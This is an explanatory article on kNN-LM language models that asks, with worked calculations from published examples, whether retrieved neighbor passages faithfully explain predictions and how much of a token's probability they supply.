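# Do retrieved contexts explain the predictions of nearest-neighbor language models?

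## How a nearest-neighbor language model predicts, and what its neighbors are said to explain

A nearest-neighbor language model predicts the next word of a text by combining the output of an ordinary neural language model with a vote among stored pieces of text that resemble the text so far. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *Generalization through Memorization* and called it kNN-LM, after the k nearest neighbors that take part in the vote. They wanted to improve prediction, but the design also lets anyone read the pieces of text that voted for a word, a side effect that later papers advertised. Several research groups have since described those texts as an explanation of the prediction, or as its source. Judging that claim requires knowing exactly where the neighbors enter the calculation.

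### The base model and its vectors

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. A neural model does this in two stages. A stack of layers turns the context into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and a final step turns the vector into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights until the tokens that actually came next in the training text receive high probabilities. What the model learns from that text is spread across the weights, and nobody can locate a given sentence in them. In a kNN-LM, this neural model is called the base model.

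Researchers score such models by perplexity. They take the probability the model gave to each correct token in held-out text, average the negative logarithms, and exponentiate the result. A lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step.

The idea behind kNN-LM is that turning contexts into good vectors may be easier than predicting the next word from them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". Any English speaker knows that much the same words can follow both phrases, even without knowing any of Dickens's titles. If the base model places the two contexts close together, the word that followed one in stored text is a good guess for the next word in the other.

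### One prediction, step by step

Building the datastore, a searchable collection of contexts, takes a single pass over a text. At each position, the base model encodes the context c as a vector f(c), and the program saves that vector (the key) with the token that came next (the value). A text of 100 million tokens yields 100 million pairs. The base model's weights do not change.

At prediction time the base model runs on the current context x as usual. This yields its own probabilities for the next token, p_LM(y|x), and also the vector f(x), which serves as the query. The program searches the datastore for the k keys closest to the query. Each of these neighbors votes for its own value, with a weight that shrinks exponentially as its distance d from the query grows. Adding up the weights token by token gives the retrieval distribution:

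p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbors i whose value is y

The sign ∝ stands for a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token that no neighbor carries gets zero. The last step mixes the two distributions, using an interpolation weight λ between 0 and 1:

p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Retrieval therefore raises a token's probability exactly when p_kNN is higher than p_LM for that token. With λ at 0.25, it lowers the correct token's probability by a quarter if none of the neighbors is followed by that token.

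In the original experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues used a base model with 16 layers and 247 million trainable weights. It was a transformer, the standard neural architecture for text, and was trained on WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They built the datastore from the same tokens, so it contained no text that was new to the model. They retrieved k = 1,024 neighbors for each prediction and set λ to 0.25, the best value on validation text. Test perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose by about 16 percent.

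The method descends from cache models. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) describes a model that stores a document's recent vectors, each with the word that followed it, and combines the cache's prediction with the network's. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the store to all past vectors using fast approximate search, and kNN-LM later filled the store with training text.

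In a published example, a Wikipedia passage on an early New Zealand rugby team breaks off after "made a significant impact on the", and the correct next word is "development". The base model gave this word a probability of 0.124. The nearest stored context came from another passage about the same team, ended in "had a lasting impact on the", and was followed by "development". This neighbor received 0.998 of the neighbors' total weight. With λ at 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34.

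Another neighbor in the same example concerned a club called Glebe that made "a big impact on the" district. It shares its closing words with the query, yet it received only 0.00012 of the vote, about 8,000 times less than the top neighbor. Most of that difference comes from the exponential, which turns a gap in distance of about 9 into a ratio that large. Many later systems divide the distance by a tuned number, the temperature, before exponentiating. In *kNN-Prompt*, Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) used a temperature of 3 with GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019. At that setting, the same gap would give the two rugby passages a ratio of about 20 to 1, so how decisive a single passage looks depends partly on the chosen temperature.

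### The base model enters twice

The mixture formula gives a quarter of the weight to stored text and three quarters to the network, but the base model influences both parts. It encoded every stored context as well as the current one, and the distance between its encodings determines which passages count as similar. No human judgment of similarity goes into the retrieval, which *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) describes as "completely latent", with no supervised ranking.

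The gain from a datastore depends on how the contexts are encoded. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six different internal states of the base model's final layer as the vector f(c), tuning λ afresh for each and keeping the text, base model and number of neighbors the same. Perplexity on their validation text was 17.96 without a datastore, 17.14 with the worst of the six vectors and 16.06 with the best, so the best vector gave more than twice the gain of the worst. Shi and colleagues used one GPT-2 model to encode the contexts and another to make the base prediction. On two sets of reviews, a larger encoder brought substantial gains whatever the size of the base model.

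A retrieved passage does not show why the system retrieved it, because the system compares vectors rather than text. Each datastore entry holds a vector and one token, and the readable text comes from looking up the matching place in the source. In the WikiText-103 experiment, each key encoded at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text, but the published examples show only a sentence or two. The feature that brought a stored context close to the query may be in those sentences or well before them.

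### Why readers take the neighbors for reasons

People have long explained decisions by pointing to similar cases. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a way to do this with neural networks, called "explanation by example". After the network makes a prediction, one finds the training examples whose internal vectors are closest to the input's and presents them with the prediction. The paper compares this to the way doctors often cite case studies to support a treatment. Because the neighbors are found only after the prediction is made, they play no part in it.

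The retrieved neighbors in a kNN-LM do contribute to its prediction, which makes it tempting to treat them as reasons for it. Each neighbor's weight is a known number that enters the final probability without passing through another layer of the network. Each neighbor can also be traced to a passage that a person can read, and an operator who dislikes the passage can delete the entry.

The 2019 paper mentions interpretability only as a main motive for similar models in computer vision, and justifies its own method by its perplexity results. A year later, Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) made the claim explicitly for text. Their paper, *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, applied the method to translation and called such models interpretable "because the data used to make the prediction can be directly inspected". Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling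 with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, wrote that retrieved examples give information about "the provenance of the model's predictions". *SILO Language Models* (2023) used a kNN-LM datastore to reduce legal risk from copyrighted text and concluded that the approach "supports sentence-level data attribution". A position paper by Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, makes the claim in its title, though it covers a much wider family of systems, most of which place retrieved text in the model's input.

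These words amount to different claims. The claim that a passage can be inspected is modest and true. Provenance is a claim about origin, and sentence-level attribution adds that one can name the particular text responsible.

Even the modest version needs a qualification, because the neighbors show only part of the data behind a prediction. In the translation paper, the German-English datastore held about 770 million tokens. The base model had trained on that material and on more than 10 billion tokens of machine-translated text, which also contributed to the predictions but couldn't be inspected through the neighbors.

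The claim that neighbors explain a prediction is better supported for methods that predict from the neighbors alone. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) holds that when such a method predicts accurately, the neighbors show "which training data points are driving the prediction". A kNN-LM also draws on a base language model, which may drive the prediction instead, so writers who apply the same statement to it leave out a step in the argument.

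The idea remains in use. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses the kNN-LM datastore to attribute generated tokens to parts of a context. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write that retrieval-based models expose "useful evidence" outside the network's weights. That wording is more careful than "the data used to make the prediction", since evidence can be relevant to a prediction without having produced it.

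### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

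Retrieved passages easily seem plausible as explanations because they are fluent human prose and the search picks them for their closeness to the query. A reader will nearly always find something they share with the text at hand. An example in *kNN-Prompt* shows how easily such an explanation can be found. Asked for the topic of a news item about a possible delay to Sony's PSP, a handheld game console, the base model answered "sports", and retrieval corrected this to "technology". Shi and colleagues attribute the correction to a match on the word "Sony" in one of the retrieved neighbors, which they say resolved the ambiguity of "games".

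The paper prints two neighbors. One mentions Sony and is at a distance of 33.7 from the query. The other is slightly closer, at 33.5, and doesn't mention Sony. It remarks on references to a game in "other articles about" software. If the printed distances were used in the vote, then at a temperature of 3 this second passage carried about 7 percent more weight than the first. It visibly shares with the prompt a mention of games and the closing word "about". The Sony explanation may still be right, since the paper shows only two of the 1,024 neighbors used, but the example doesn't establish it.

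The share of the vote held by unprinted passages varies a great deal from case to case. In the rugby example, a single passage held practically the entire vote, so printing it shows nearly all of the retrieval side. In another example from the 2019 paper, on a species of mushroom, the four printed neighbors together held about 0.11 of the vote, and the passages that held the rest were not printed. Khandelwal and colleagues also chose their examples from cases in which retrieval did much better than the base model. That is a sensible way to find out why a method helps, but it gives little evidence of what neighbors look like for an ordinary token.

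The vote is part of the computation by design, but that alone doesn't show that it faithfully explains the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this inference: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They point to attention, a mechanism inside neural networks that puts visible weights on the words of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations, and later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

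In one respect, a kNN-LM's retrieval weights are better suited than attention weights to explaining a prediction. They feed the output directly instead of passing through more layers, so their contribution to the final probability can be calculated. They do not show why the retrieved passages were nearest or what the system would have done without them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend that human judges have no role in testing faithfulness, because a person who finds a neighbor relevant has measured plausibility. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, possibly different for different inputs, since almost every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. This second recommendation suits retrieved contexts because the rugby passage and the four mushroom passages account for very different amounts of what the system did, even though the same system retrieved them with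 the same settings.

### Three meanings of one question

The question of whether a neighbor explains a token can be about how much probability the neighbor supplied, what would change without it, or whether the knowledge behind the prediction came from it. Another published example illustrates the difference. The test passage is about a singer whose first operatic role, in 1909, was "Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The base model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the retrieval distribution gave it 0.624. The strongest neighbor, with 0.356 of the total retrieval weight, was a passage about Gustav Mahler, who brought five new operas to a theatre, including Bizet's *Carmen*.

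With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "Carmen" is 0.281, of which the Mahler passage contributed 0.25 × 0.356 = 0.089. The token's retrieval share is the sum of such contributions from all neighbors, divided by the final probability. These values are exact for the given model, datastore and λ, and calculating them requires no experiment.

Removing the Mahler passage would lower the final probability of "Carmen" by about 0.05, a little over half of the 0.089 that the passage had supplied. The loss is smaller because rescaling redistributes the passage's weight among the remaining neighbors, several of which also carry "Carmen", including a passage about London opera premieres. Their combined share would rise from 0.268 to about 0.42, leaving a final probability near 0.23. (This ignores the neighbor that would enter the set of 1,024, which would have very little weight because it is the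 most distant.) Removing a neighbor may change almost nothing when many others carry the same token, but it can eliminate everything retrieval added to the token's probability when no others do.

Neither figure shows whether the knowledge came from the passage. The base model was also trained on the Mahler passage, along with every other mention of Bizet in WikiText-103. Deleting all the neighbors would not change the 0.167 probability it gives "Carmen" on its own, or the vectors that placed an opera singer's biography near an article on Mahler. To find out what the network learned from the passage, one would have to retrain it without that text. Ley and colleagues make the same distinction for their own architecture. They separate what happens when someone intervenes on the parts of a fixed model from what would change if data were removed and the model retrained, averaged over several runs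 because training is partly random. They regard both as legitimate targets.

The datastore is more plausibly the source of a prediction when it holds text that the base model never trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this with a model trained on Wikipedia and evaluated on books, where its perplexity was 34.84. Adding a datastore built from other books lowered it to 20.47 without further training, and the best λ for this kind of transfer was 0.65 instead of 0.25. An improvement that large must involve the stored books, although the encoder that made them searchable was still trained on Wikipedia. *SILO Language Models* uses the same separation to manage legal risk, training the base model only on permissively licensed text and keeping riskier material in the datastore, where a rights holder can have it removed. Deletion then removes the copy that the system was using, whereas in the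 original WikiText-103 setup the base model's weights keep whatever it learned from the deleted passage.

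## Calculating how much of a prediction the neighbors supplied

The final probability is a sum, so anyone who knows the neighbors' weights, the base model's probability and λ can calculate by hand how much of it came from the neighbors.

### One term per neighbor

Write wᵢ for the weight of neighbor i after rescaling, so that the weights of all k neighbors add up to 1. The retrieval distribution gives each token the summed weights of the neighbors that carry it, which turns the mixture formula into

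p(y|x) = Σ λwᵢ + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x), with the sum running over the neighbors whose value is y

Neighbor i therefore adds λwᵢ to the probability of its own token and nothing to the probability of any other. Together, the neighbors add exactly λ, divided among their tokens. If λ is 0.25, retrieval can add at most 0.25 to a token's probability, and it adds that much only when every neighbor has that token.

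In these terms, the retrieval share is

share = λ p_kNN / (λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM)

The limit of λ applies to the amount supplied. The share can come close to 100 percent if the base model gave the token almost nothing. Dividing the neighbors' part by the base model's part makes this easier to see:

share / (1 − share) = λ/(1 − λ) × p_kNN/p_LM

At λ = 0.25 the first factor is one third, so the neighbors supply more than half of a token's probability only if p_kNN is more than three times p_LM. If the two are equal, the share is λ. Retrieval raised the token's probability if the share is above λ and lowered it if the share is below λ. At λ = 0.25, a token that got 20 percent of its probability from the neighbors would therefore have been more likely without them.

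The retrieval share can also be read as a probability. Suppose the system chose each token in two steps. With probability λ, it would draw a neighbor at random according to the weights and copy that neighbor's token. Otherwise, it would draw a token from the base model. This procedure gives every token the same probability as the mixture formula. If the result is "development", the retrieval share is the probability that the word came from a neighbor, and λwᵢ divided by the word's final probability is the probability that it came from neighbor i. Over text sampled from the mixture, the share averages λ however good or bad the neighbors are, so a report that a quarter of such a text came from retrieval reflects only the value of λ.

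The contributions of the base model and the neighbors sum to a token's probability. Perplexity averages log probabilities, however, and a neighbor's share of a log probability depends on the order in which the contributions are counted. If the base model and two neighbors each contribute 0.1 to the probability, the first neighbor counted doubles the running total, from 0.1 to 0.2, while the second raises it by only half, to 0.3.

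### Five published predictions

Khandelwal and colleagues reported the probability of the correct token under the neighbors alone and under the base model alone for five examples from WikiText-103. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures, with λ set to 0.25.

| Correct token | Neighbors alone | Base model alone | Final probability | Retrieval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
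| honour | 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.2675 | 93% |
| development | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.3425 | 73% |
| develops | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 60% |
| Carmen | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 55% |
| 1998 | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.617 | 39% |

One passage describes Anzac Day, when thousands of people in Australia, New Zealand and Turkey gather at memorials, and its next word is "honour". The datastore contained a nearly identical paragraph, also followed by "honour", and this single entry received 0.995 of the vote. Another passage, about the rock band U2, ends with "For the PopMart Tour of 1997–", and the next word is "1998". The top neighbor, with 0.936 of the vote, gives the dates of the same tour in a passage about one of the band's songs.

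These two explanations and the rugby passage behind "development" look about equally good to a reader. Each shows a stored text on the same subject that breaks off in the same way and continues with the right word. But the neighbors supplied 93 percent of the probability in one case and 39 percent in another. The vote was nearly unanimous all three times, so almost all of the difference comes from the base model, which already gave "1998" a probability of one half. A display that shows the retrieved passage but not p_LM omits the number that best separates these cases.

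The share can also mislead if it appears without the final probability. "Develops", from the passage on a species of mushroom, has a higher retrieval share than "Carmen", and the neighbors supplied most of its probability. But its final probability is very small, and the neighbors contributed less than 0.008 to it.

These shares are high partly because the authors had picked cases that favored retrieval. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) compared the two probabilities for every token of the WikiText-103 validation text. The neighbors gave the correct token at least as much probability as the base model did in only 39 percent of cases. With λ at 0.25, which was also their tuned value, the neighbors therefore supplied less than a quarter of the correct token's probability in the other 61 percent.

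He and colleagues also tested a base model on a kind of text it had not been trained on. They took a model trained on news and gave it a datastore of 19 million tokens of legal text. Perplexity on legal text fell from about 106 to under 13, and the neighbors matched or beat the base model on 76 percent of tokens. The best λ was 0.9, so the neighbors supplied at least 90 percent of the final probability for that 76 percent. In a system like this one, the retrieved passages account for most of the typical prediction, while in the WikiText-103 system they usually account for a small part.

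Developers usually choose λ by tuning it for the lowest perplexity on a whole validation text, so the neighbors' share of the prediction for any one token depends partly on all the other tokens. If λ were 0.65, the value that worked best for a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books, the neighbors' share for "1998" would be 78 percent instead of 39, even with the same retrieved passage and base model output.

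### What to report besides the share

Even when the neighbors supplied a large share of a token's probability, retrieval may not have changed the output, because many systems output whichever token is most probable. Retrieval raised the probability of "1998" from 0.503 to 0.617, but the token would have ranked first anyway, since the base model already gave it more probability than all other tokens combined.

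In general, retrieval puts a token y ahead of a rival r that the base model preferred if

λ [p_kNN(y) − p_kNN(r)] > (1 − λ) [p_LM(r) − p_LM(y)]

At λ = 0.25, a unanimous vote by the neighbors can overturn the base model's preference only if the preferred word leads by less than 1/3 in probability. When λ is above 0.5, a unanimous vote always wins. In the printed example, a word to which the base model gave a probability of 0.36 would still have beaten "honour", despite the neighbors' 93 percent share. The example gives no probabilities for rival words, so it doesn't show whether the near-copy of the paragraph changed the top-ranked word. A developer can check this for any token by setting λ to zero and seeing whether the same token still ranks first.

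A report should also mention the neighbors that have a different next token. They add nothing to the chosen token's probability, but they take up part of the weight λ taken from the base model. Overall, retrieval changes the chosen token's probability by λ(p_kNN − p_LM), which can be negative. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from a system built on GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, with λ set to 0.25. One is a passage about an experiment on honey bees, which were "less mobile as they became more", and the next word is "intoxicated". The next tokens of the three nearest neighbors were "in", "with" and "intoxicated".

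Averaged over the occurrences of "intoxicated" in the test text, the base model gave the word a probability of 0.518 and the neighbors gave it 0.137. Mixing them produced an average of 0.423, of which the neighbors supplied about 8 percent. Retrieval therefore lowered the word's average probability by almost 0.1, although someone who saw only the third neighbor, which did support the word, would probably conclude that retrieval helped. For "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, the average fell from 0.320 to 0.247, and in the printed example the three nearest neighbors predicted "the", "Perl" and "a".

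*TokenShapley* instead gives opposing neighbors negative credit. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The method considers every possible subset of the datastore and checks whether adding a given entry makes the neighbor vote succeed or fail. An entry's credit is the average of these changes, weighted so that every subset size counts equally. For example, a datastore might have two entries, with only the closest available entry voting. If the closer entry carries the wrong token and the farther one carries the right token, the vote succeeds with the farther entry alone and fails when the closer one is added. The closer entry receives −½ and the farther one +½. Under the additive accounting, both would get zero credit for the right token, the closer entry because it added nothing to that token's probability and the farther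 one because it had no vote.

The two methods measure different things. Shapley credit of this kind covers only the vote and has no term for the base model, so it cannot measure how much of a kNN-LM's final probability the neighbors supplied. *TokenShapley* uses a separate nearest-neighbor model for a different purpose, which is to trace output to parts of a prompt.

The last figure to report is the number of neighbors needed to make up 90 percent of the weight. For "honour", "development" and "1998", one is enough. For "develops", the top neighbor had a weight of 0.031, so at least 29 are needed. But that neighbor supplied nearly all of the weight for "develops" itself, and most of the remaining weight went to other words. The count is therefore worth making twice, once over all the weight and once over only the weight for the token in question.

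The final probability of "1998" was 0.617 at λ = 0.25, and retrieval supplied 0.240 of it. The top-ranked token would have been the same without retrieval. A single passage accounted for 94 percent of the vote, and about 4 percent went to other tokens.

### Temperature and long lists of neighbors

A single passage could dominate these votes because the original system used unscaled distances, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures make the weights more even. In the rugby example, if the four printed passages were the only neighbors, the one about the same rugby team would get over 99.9 percent of the vote at a temperature of 1, about 50 percent at 10 and about 27 percent at 100. The last of the four, about a series of games with anime and manga adaptations, would have about a millionth of the top passage's weight at a temperature of 1 and about a quarter of it at 10.

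Nishida and colleagues point out that as the temperature approaches infinity, distance stops mattering and the vote becomes a simple count. With 1,024 neighbors, three displayed passages would then make up 0.3 percent of the vote, and each would add only about 0.00024 to the probability of its token at λ = 0.25.

High temperatures are common because they often improve predictions. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 10 or 100 worked best in all their translation experiments, and explained that spreading the weight more evenly across neighbors avoids overfitting to the most similar passages. Nishida and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000 and chose 10, with 1,024 neighbors. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found that a temperature of 1 happened to be nearly ideal for the first kNN-LM, but that in other settings the wrong temperature could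 worsen perplexity by up to 3.7 percent. A report should give the resulting weights, because the temperature is of little use to a reader without the distances between vectors, which vary from model to model.

Even when the neighbors have nearly equal weights, a prediction can be easy to understand if they agree. In one of the translation examples, the system had to choose the English word "military" and retrieved eight neighbors, all of which supplied that word. The four printed neighbors have weights between 0.123 and 0.132, close to the 0.125 each would have if all eight counted equally. One passage concerns a Turkish prime minister and another the 1932 assassination of a Japanese prime minister. No single passage can be identified as the source of the word, but the list shows a pattern, since most of the printed passages are about control or authority over the armed forces.

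However, that example is unusually easy to interpret. Khandelwal and colleagues produced it with eight neighbors and λ set to 1, so the prediction came entirely from the neighbors. For their reported translation results, they used 64 neighbors and mixed in the translation model's own probabilities. A developer who cares about readability could keep the list short in a real system too. In the original WikiText-103 experiment, eight neighbors were enough to beat the best earlier result, although perplexity kept improving up to 1,024 neighbors.

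The retrieval share also depends on whether the distances are approximate or exact. Xu and colleagues used a search program that returns approximate distances, and the best λ was 0.271. When they recomputed exact distances for the same neighbors, the best λ fell to 0.176. For a token that the neighbors and the base model rate equally, this would lower the retrieval share from 27 to 18 percent.

Temperature can also be learned. *kNN-Adapter* (2023) describes training either one temperature for the whole list or a separate one for each neighbor. With separate temperatures, a more distant neighbor with a high enough temperature can outweigh the closest one, so the most influential passage may be in the middle of a list sorted by distance.

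### When a network sets the weights

So far λ has been a single number for the whole text. He and colleagues trained a small network to choose it separately for each token, mainly to save time by skipping searches where the neighbors won't help. The network has four hidden layers of 128 units. Its inputs are the base model's context vector, the highest probability the base model gave to any token, and the entropy of its prediction, which measures how evenly it spread its probability. They also include counts from the training text, such as how many different words followed the last few tokens there.

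He and colleagues trained the network on 90 percent of the validation text to make the mixture as accurate as possible, with a penalty that pushes λ toward zero. They then skipped the search wherever the predicted λ was lowest. With half the searches skipped, perplexity on the test text was 16.67, compared with 16.65 for the full system, and the program ran almost twice as fast.

The additive accounting still works here, using each token's λ instead of the fixed value. For half of the tokens, the retrieval share is zero. Searching the datastore for such a token afterward might turn up passages that look convincing, but they would not have contributed to the prediction.

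For the remaining tokens, the share now depends on a second neural network. As the example of "1998" showed, the share can double with λ alone, so a full explanation would have to say why the network chose the value it did. The retrieved passages cannot answer this. The network has to decide before the search takes place, so none of its inputs describes the neighbors. A high λ reflects a forecast, based on the context and the base model's uncertainty, that retrieval will be useful. (Other designs set λ by how similar the retrieved neighbors are to the query.)

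The network's choices are also hard to trace to any one input. With half of the searches skipped, He and colleagues measured a perplexity of 16.63 using all the inputs, 16.71 without the context vector, and 16.77 without the base model's highest probability and entropy. The inputs evidently overlap, so the network can largely make up for a missing one. Most of the benefit came from choosing where to skip the search, and it remained when λ was constant everywhere else. This suggests a simpler design in which the network decides only whether to search, and the neighbors' share in predicting every other token follows from one published value of λ.

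A network can also change the weights of individual neighbors. In *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) added a network called a Rescorer to a kNN-LM based on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The Rescorer computes a score for each retrieved neighbor, and the system combines this score with the distance to obtain the neighbor's weight. They trained it to distinguish a neighbor that carried the correct next token from ten that did not. Compared with weighting the same neighbors by distance alone, rescoring noticeably increased how often their vote gave the correct token more probability than the base model did.

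Each neighbor still contributes λwᵢ, but its weight no longer depends only on how close its context is to the query. The Rescorer also takes as input the vector for the word that followed the stored context. Two passages at the same distance from the query can therefore receive different weights because different words followed them, and a reader who compares only the contexts cannot explain the difference.

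## Comparing the neighbors with the query

The distance that determines a neighbor's weight is a single number combining everything the base model encoded about the two contexts, so it doesn't show what they have in common. They may share a run of words, a subject, a grammatical pattern or a type of document. They may also share none of these and be close only because the base model predicts the same kind of word next in both. This last possibility always needs checking, because the vectors come from a network trained to predict the next word.

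### What neighbors share in published examples

The table compares four neighbors that Khandelwal and colleagues printed with their queries. The counts of shared words cover only the text on display.

| Correct next word | Neighbor | Weight | Final words shared | Longest shared run | Same subject | Same next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | Anzac Day | 0.995 | 2 | 37 | yes | yes |
| honour | A yearly gathering in Memphis | 0.0086 | 1 | 5 | no | no |
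| development | The same rugby team | 0.998 | 3 | 6 | yes | yes |
| development | A series of games | 0.00000092 | 5 | 5 | no | yes |

The Anzac Day paragraph is nearly identical to the query's paragraph, but their endings share only "Turkey, to". In the rugby rows, the passage about games ends in "a significant impact on the", exactly as the query does, and continues with the correct word. The passage about the rugby team matches only "impact on the", but it received about a million times more weight. Neither the final words nor the next word can explain that ranking, and the obvious remaining difference is the subject.

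Other neighbors have much less in common with the query. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) built kNN-LMs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their test questions lists some violins, trombones, trumpets and a flute, and asks how many instruments there are. The neighbors printed in the paper are about the completion time of a route and the length of a password. They resemble the question only in that a number comes next. The kNN-LM answered 10, while the base model alone correctly answered 11.

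The printed neighbors for a question about the largest supermarket chain in the UK are only partly relevant. They are about British supermarkets and end just before the name of a chain, as in "Supermarket giant", followed by "Asda". They match the question's subject and grammar, but none of them ranks the chains by size. The system answered "Asda", although the base model alone had correctly answered "Tesco". Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, but the neighbors covered only *Stargate SG-1*.

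Poorly matched neighbors can also produce a correct answer. A system built on Llama-2 correctly classified a sentence as positive using a datastore of mathematics textbooks. The retrieved tokens were positive words, but their contexts had nothing to do with the sentence. Geng and colleagues call the success coincidental. They chose most of their examples to explain failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often neighbors match this badly.

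### Sorting predictions by similarity

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues used the base model and datastore of the original WikiText-103 experiment. They sorted the validation queries by distance to the nearest neighbor, divided them into 20 equal groups, and measured how much retrieval lowered perplexity in each. Retrieval helped most in the groups with the closest neighbors.

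Drozdov and colleagues repeated the sorting with TF-IDF, which needs no neural network. It compares texts by the words they contain, ignores word order, and gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. They applied it to the last 32 tokens of each context and kept the same neighbors as before. The benefit of retrieval followed much the same pattern, so word overlap predicts when retrieval will help about as well as vector distance does.

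This doesn't show that the search works by matching words. A near-copy of the query scores well on both measures, so they must agree in such cases. The test also used TF-IDF only to score neighbors that the vector search had already found, so it can't show whether a search by word overlap would have found equally useful passages.

Drozdov and colleagues also grouped the validation tokens by the part of speech of the correct next word. Adjectives were among the hardest words for the base model, with a perplexity of 105.37, and retrieval lowered this by 16.3 percent. The other high-perplexity categories (adverbs, nouns, numerals, proper nouns and verbs) also improved more than the rest. Every category improved, so retrieval helps with more than names and facts. However, because the tokens were grouped by the correct next word, these results don't show whether the neighbors had the same grammar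 as the query.

These findings led to a system that sets λ by similarity. Drozdov and colleagues divided the queries into 32 groups by the distance to the nearest neighbor and tuned a separate λ for each group on validation text. Test perplexity fell from 16.12 with a fixed λ to 15.50, or to 15.54 when they grouped the queries by TF-IDF instead. λ is easier to interpret here than when a network chooses it before the search, because a high λ generally means that the nearest stored context was unusually close.

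When the system retrieved few neighbors, basing λ on word overlap (TF-IDF) gave lower validation perplexity than basing it on vector distance. Perplexity was 16.38 with TF-IDF and 16.63 with vector distance for one neighbor, and 16.06 and 16.19 for eight. An interface that shows a reader only a few passages could therefore usefully display word overlap next to the distance.

### Removing long shared phrases

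To test the role of word overlap more directly, Drozdov and colleagues removed stored passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text, along with the entries in a 200-token window centered on each match. They did not change the keys of the remaining entries. They ran the test on WikiText-103 and on PG-19, a collection of books. For PG-19, they trained a base model of the same design on 2,000 books. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the original improvement that remained.

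| Test text | Base model alone | Full datastore | Overlaps removed | Gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 24% |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 85% |

With the full datastore, retrieval lowered perplexity by almost the same proportion on WikiText-103 (13.6 percent) and PG-19 (13.8 percent). These figures don't show that the neighbors helped in different ways. On WikiText-103, most of the improvement depended on passages that repeated parts of the evaluation text or were close to such repetitions. Drozdov and colleagues note that this benchmark contains a lot of duplicate text, and they expect books to repeat each other less. On the validation texts, 36 percent of the gain remained without such passages on WikiText-103 and 90 percent on PG-19, so the contrast is stable even though the exact fractions vary with the sample.

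A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Nishida and colleagues made a new split of WikiText-103 because the standard test and training texts had so many words in common. In their system, based on GPT2-XL, retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the standard test text but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one. The reduced overlap may explain the smaller improvement, but so may the rare words with which they deliberately filled the new test text, since the neighbors of rare words often carry the wrong token.

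The 200-token window makes the removal test harder to interpret. It removes about 100 tokens on each side of a shared phrase, and this text is usually on the same subject. Some of the loss on WikiText-103 may come from removing relevant passages that shared no long phrase with the query. The filter also checks each stored passage against the entire evaluation text, so a phrase in one test article removes entries that might have helped with another.

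In another respect, the filter removes too little. Each key encodes a long stretch of preceding text, so an entry 150 tokens after a shared phrase stayed in the datastore even though its vector still encoded that phrase. The two datastores probably also shrank by different amounts, since one corpus is more repetitive. Removing equal amounts of randomly chosen text from each would show how much of the drop was due to size alone.

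The choice of eight words also matters, because shorter matches survive the filter. Evidence on how much these matches can help comes from RETRO, a related design that retrieves chunks of text and feeds them into the network's layers. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) trained a version of RETRO and compared its predictions with and without retrieval. For each token, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that token, also appeared in a retrieved chunk.

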